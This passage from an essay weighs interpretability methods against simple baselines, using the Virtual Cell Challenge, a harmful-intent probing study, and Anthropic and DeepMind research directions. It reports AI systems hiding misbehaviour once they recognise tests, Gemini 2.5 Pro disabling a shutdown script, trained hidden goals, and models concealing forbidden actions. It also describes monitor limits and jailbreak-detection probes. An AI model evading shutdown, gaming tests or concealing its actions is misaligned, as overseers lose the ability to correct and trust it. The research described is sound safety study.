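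The organisers used three scores. The first measured whether a team had identified the genes whose expression changed. The second was the average error across all genes. The third, the discrimination score, measured whether the predicted response to a knock-down was closer to the real response to that knock-down than to the real responses to others.

Almost every team had a higher average error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise scores worse than the baseline, so the leading teams ignored average error and worked on the other two scores. One team showed that exaggerating a prediction could raise its discrimination score.

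An invented example with two genes shows how. Suppose the real response to one knock-down is (+1, −1), another knock-down has no effect, and a team predicts (+0.3, −0.3) for the first. If distance is the sum of the differences for each gene, the prediction is 1.4 from the real response and 0.6 from no effect, so it matches the wrong knock-down. If the team multiplies its prediction by ten, the distances become 4 and 6, and the prediction matches the right one. The team has learned nothing new about the cell, and its average error per gene has risen from 0.7 to 2.

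A team from BioMap Research won the $100,000 first prize. It combined a foundation model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data, because neural networks alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines. The runner-up noticed that the discrimination score carried about twice the weight of the score for changed genes, and designed its entry accordingly. The third team used a statistical method that pooled results from other cell lines, then scaled its predictions to suit the discrimination score.

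Arc Institute added a Generalist Prize during the contest, for the best average rank across seven scores. Altos Labs won it with a neural network trained on about seven million cells. The organisers concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics, though they had improved at telling knock-downs apart and at finding the genes that respond.

The 2026 task was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) asked for predictions in six cell lines, giving teams only the normal state of each line and a list of genes to knock down. This task is closer to what doctors need, since many diseased cells can't be kept alive in a laboratory for experiments. Three lines were for the public leaderboard and three for the final ranking, which used six scores. Entries closed on 5 November, and the winners were due later that month.

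### What a cell model may have learned

Biologists might still learn little about regulation from a network that predicted cells well. Most of the training data for foundation models come from undisturbed cells and show which genes are active together. This can lead to the fan-out error seen in the DREAM contests, in which genes that share a regulator are mistaken for genes that regulate each other. A researcher who found a strong link between two genes inside such a network would still need an experiment to test whether one regulates the other in the cell.

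The benchmarks suggest that co-expression is much of what these networks contain. Training on knock-downs helped prediction far more than training on undisturbed cells. *The Delta Gap* also compared two ways of predicting an unfamiliar knock-down. Spreading its effect along a map of co-expressed genes scored 0.103, while using the known responses of similar knock-downs scored 0.211. The second method would have scored 0.592 if it had used the knock-downs that really were similar. So the training data already contained responses close to the correct ones, and the difficulty was identifying which genes act alike, which a good regulatory network would help with.

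Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about interpreting such networks. He writes that AI's predictions about DNA and proteins often give people no biological insight, but that recent work shows interpretability can help. Interpretability could suggest experiments, but it can't establish on its own whether a link in the network is also a link in the cell.

### A simple probe beats the autoencoder

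In AI, the simple baseline is often a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, record a model's activations on each, and find the weights **w** and offset *b* for which the score **w**·**h** + *b* best separates the two groups, where **h** is the list of activations. A probe can detect the property without identifying any of the model's features or circuits.

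A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it tested whether the autoencoders were useful for detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 examples from the model Gemma 2 9B, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They then tested the probes on different data that included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding passage in capital letters.

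An ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts than probes built on autoencoder features, with a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999. Single features could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features together could fit them, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the autoencoder features to do better there, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

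The autoencoder caused part of the trouble by losing information. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations lowered its performance by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a reconstruction that looks accurate on average can still lack information a monitor needs.

Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary probes by adding autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

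The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the harmful-intent data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed because one of the best features for separating the groups responded to question marks. A linear probe would have relied on this difference without anyone knowing. Smith and colleagues removed the flaw before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder contributed to some of the probe's success, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can catch such problems too.

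The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether autoencoders find a model's real features. Even a perfect list of features might not produce better probes, because what people call harmful intent need not be a simple combination of them. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect the right examples. For example, a model that outputs what it represents as true and one that outputs what people already believe may give identical answers to every question people can check, so no labelled data would separate the two.

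This seems right about the experiment, but the practical result still holds, because anyone with labelled examples of harmful prompts should start with a probe.

### The pragmatic approach

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds by rotating, also leads the Google DeepMind team. In 2025 the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Later that year, Nanda and the team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should instead choose a measurable task connected to making advanced AI safe, try the simplest method first, and develop complicated methods only when simple ones fail.

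Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. The researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Autoencoder features did no better than this single direction.

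Sometimes the team did not need to look inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

The pragmatic approach can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This is a small version of the blind test that circuit research lacks. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later reported that searching the model's training data by meaning also did well, which shows why baselines matter.

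Critics worry about what this approach will leave undone. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods will survive by beating simple baselines on a metric, whether or not they produce understanding. The Virtual Cell Challenge lends some support to that worry, because some of the teams that scored well had studied the scoring. Google DeepMind's team accepts that a measurable task can diverge from the real goal, and advises researchers to keep looking for ways this could happen.

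### Should researchers give up on circuits?

Hendrycks and Hiscott had already taken a stronger position than Nanda's team, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" in AI Frontiers and arguing that it should get fewer resources. They cite a study of saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In another of their examples, researchers spent months studying a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the circuit worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

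They propose working from the top down instead, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity that correspond to broad properties such as honesty and strengthens or weakens those patterns.

The test of Sonnet 4.5 came after their article and clearly shows that looking inside a model can produce something useful. But it is also a success for their alternative, because the researchers changed a broad pattern of activity and traced no circuit. It is evidence against the claim that interpretability brings no returns, but hardly any evidence against the narrower claim that tracing circuits brings none.

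The comparison with weather is imperfect because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and measuring the atmosphere doesn't change how it behaves. Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests, so its test results could not show whether predictions about its ordinary behaviour were right.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey knows the older approach well, having been first author of the study that traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

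The update says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but it also gives other reasons for putting circuits aside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. A team could reasonably put circuits aside for these reasons even if it expected to find them eventually.

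*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The tool starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so, and they confirmed these cases with other methods.

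The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a passage could contain a false statement and still help to rebuild the activation. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a reader can't tell which part of the activation led to which words. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Which questions need a circuit?

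A prediction is enough without an explanation when somebody will check it before relying on it. A biologist who can run only 20 of thousands of possible experiments needs a model that picks promising ones, and the results will show which picks were wrong. Probes are also useful for catching known kinds of misuse, because developers can collect examples and measure how many they miss.

Predicting a system's behavior without explaining its circuits is harder in unfamiliar situations. Google DeepMind's probe still worked on new jailbreaks, but a small pilot study, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, describes a probe whose accuracy fell to chance on questions unlike its training data. A probe's score on familiar data doesn't show whether it will work on unfamiliar data. Researchers can sometimes use a circuit to predict failures in advance. Gao and colleagues,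 for example, used their bracket circuit to predict a mistake before they had seen the model make it.

Ruling out hidden behaviour requires much more. A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, and a written description of an activation may leave something out. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how the whole system works, which explaining it piece by piece does not provide. A complete set of circuits would provide that understanding in principle, but attribution graphs still leave most of a model unexplained. A harmful mechanism could be in the unexplained part, and a correct explanation of everything else would not reveal it.
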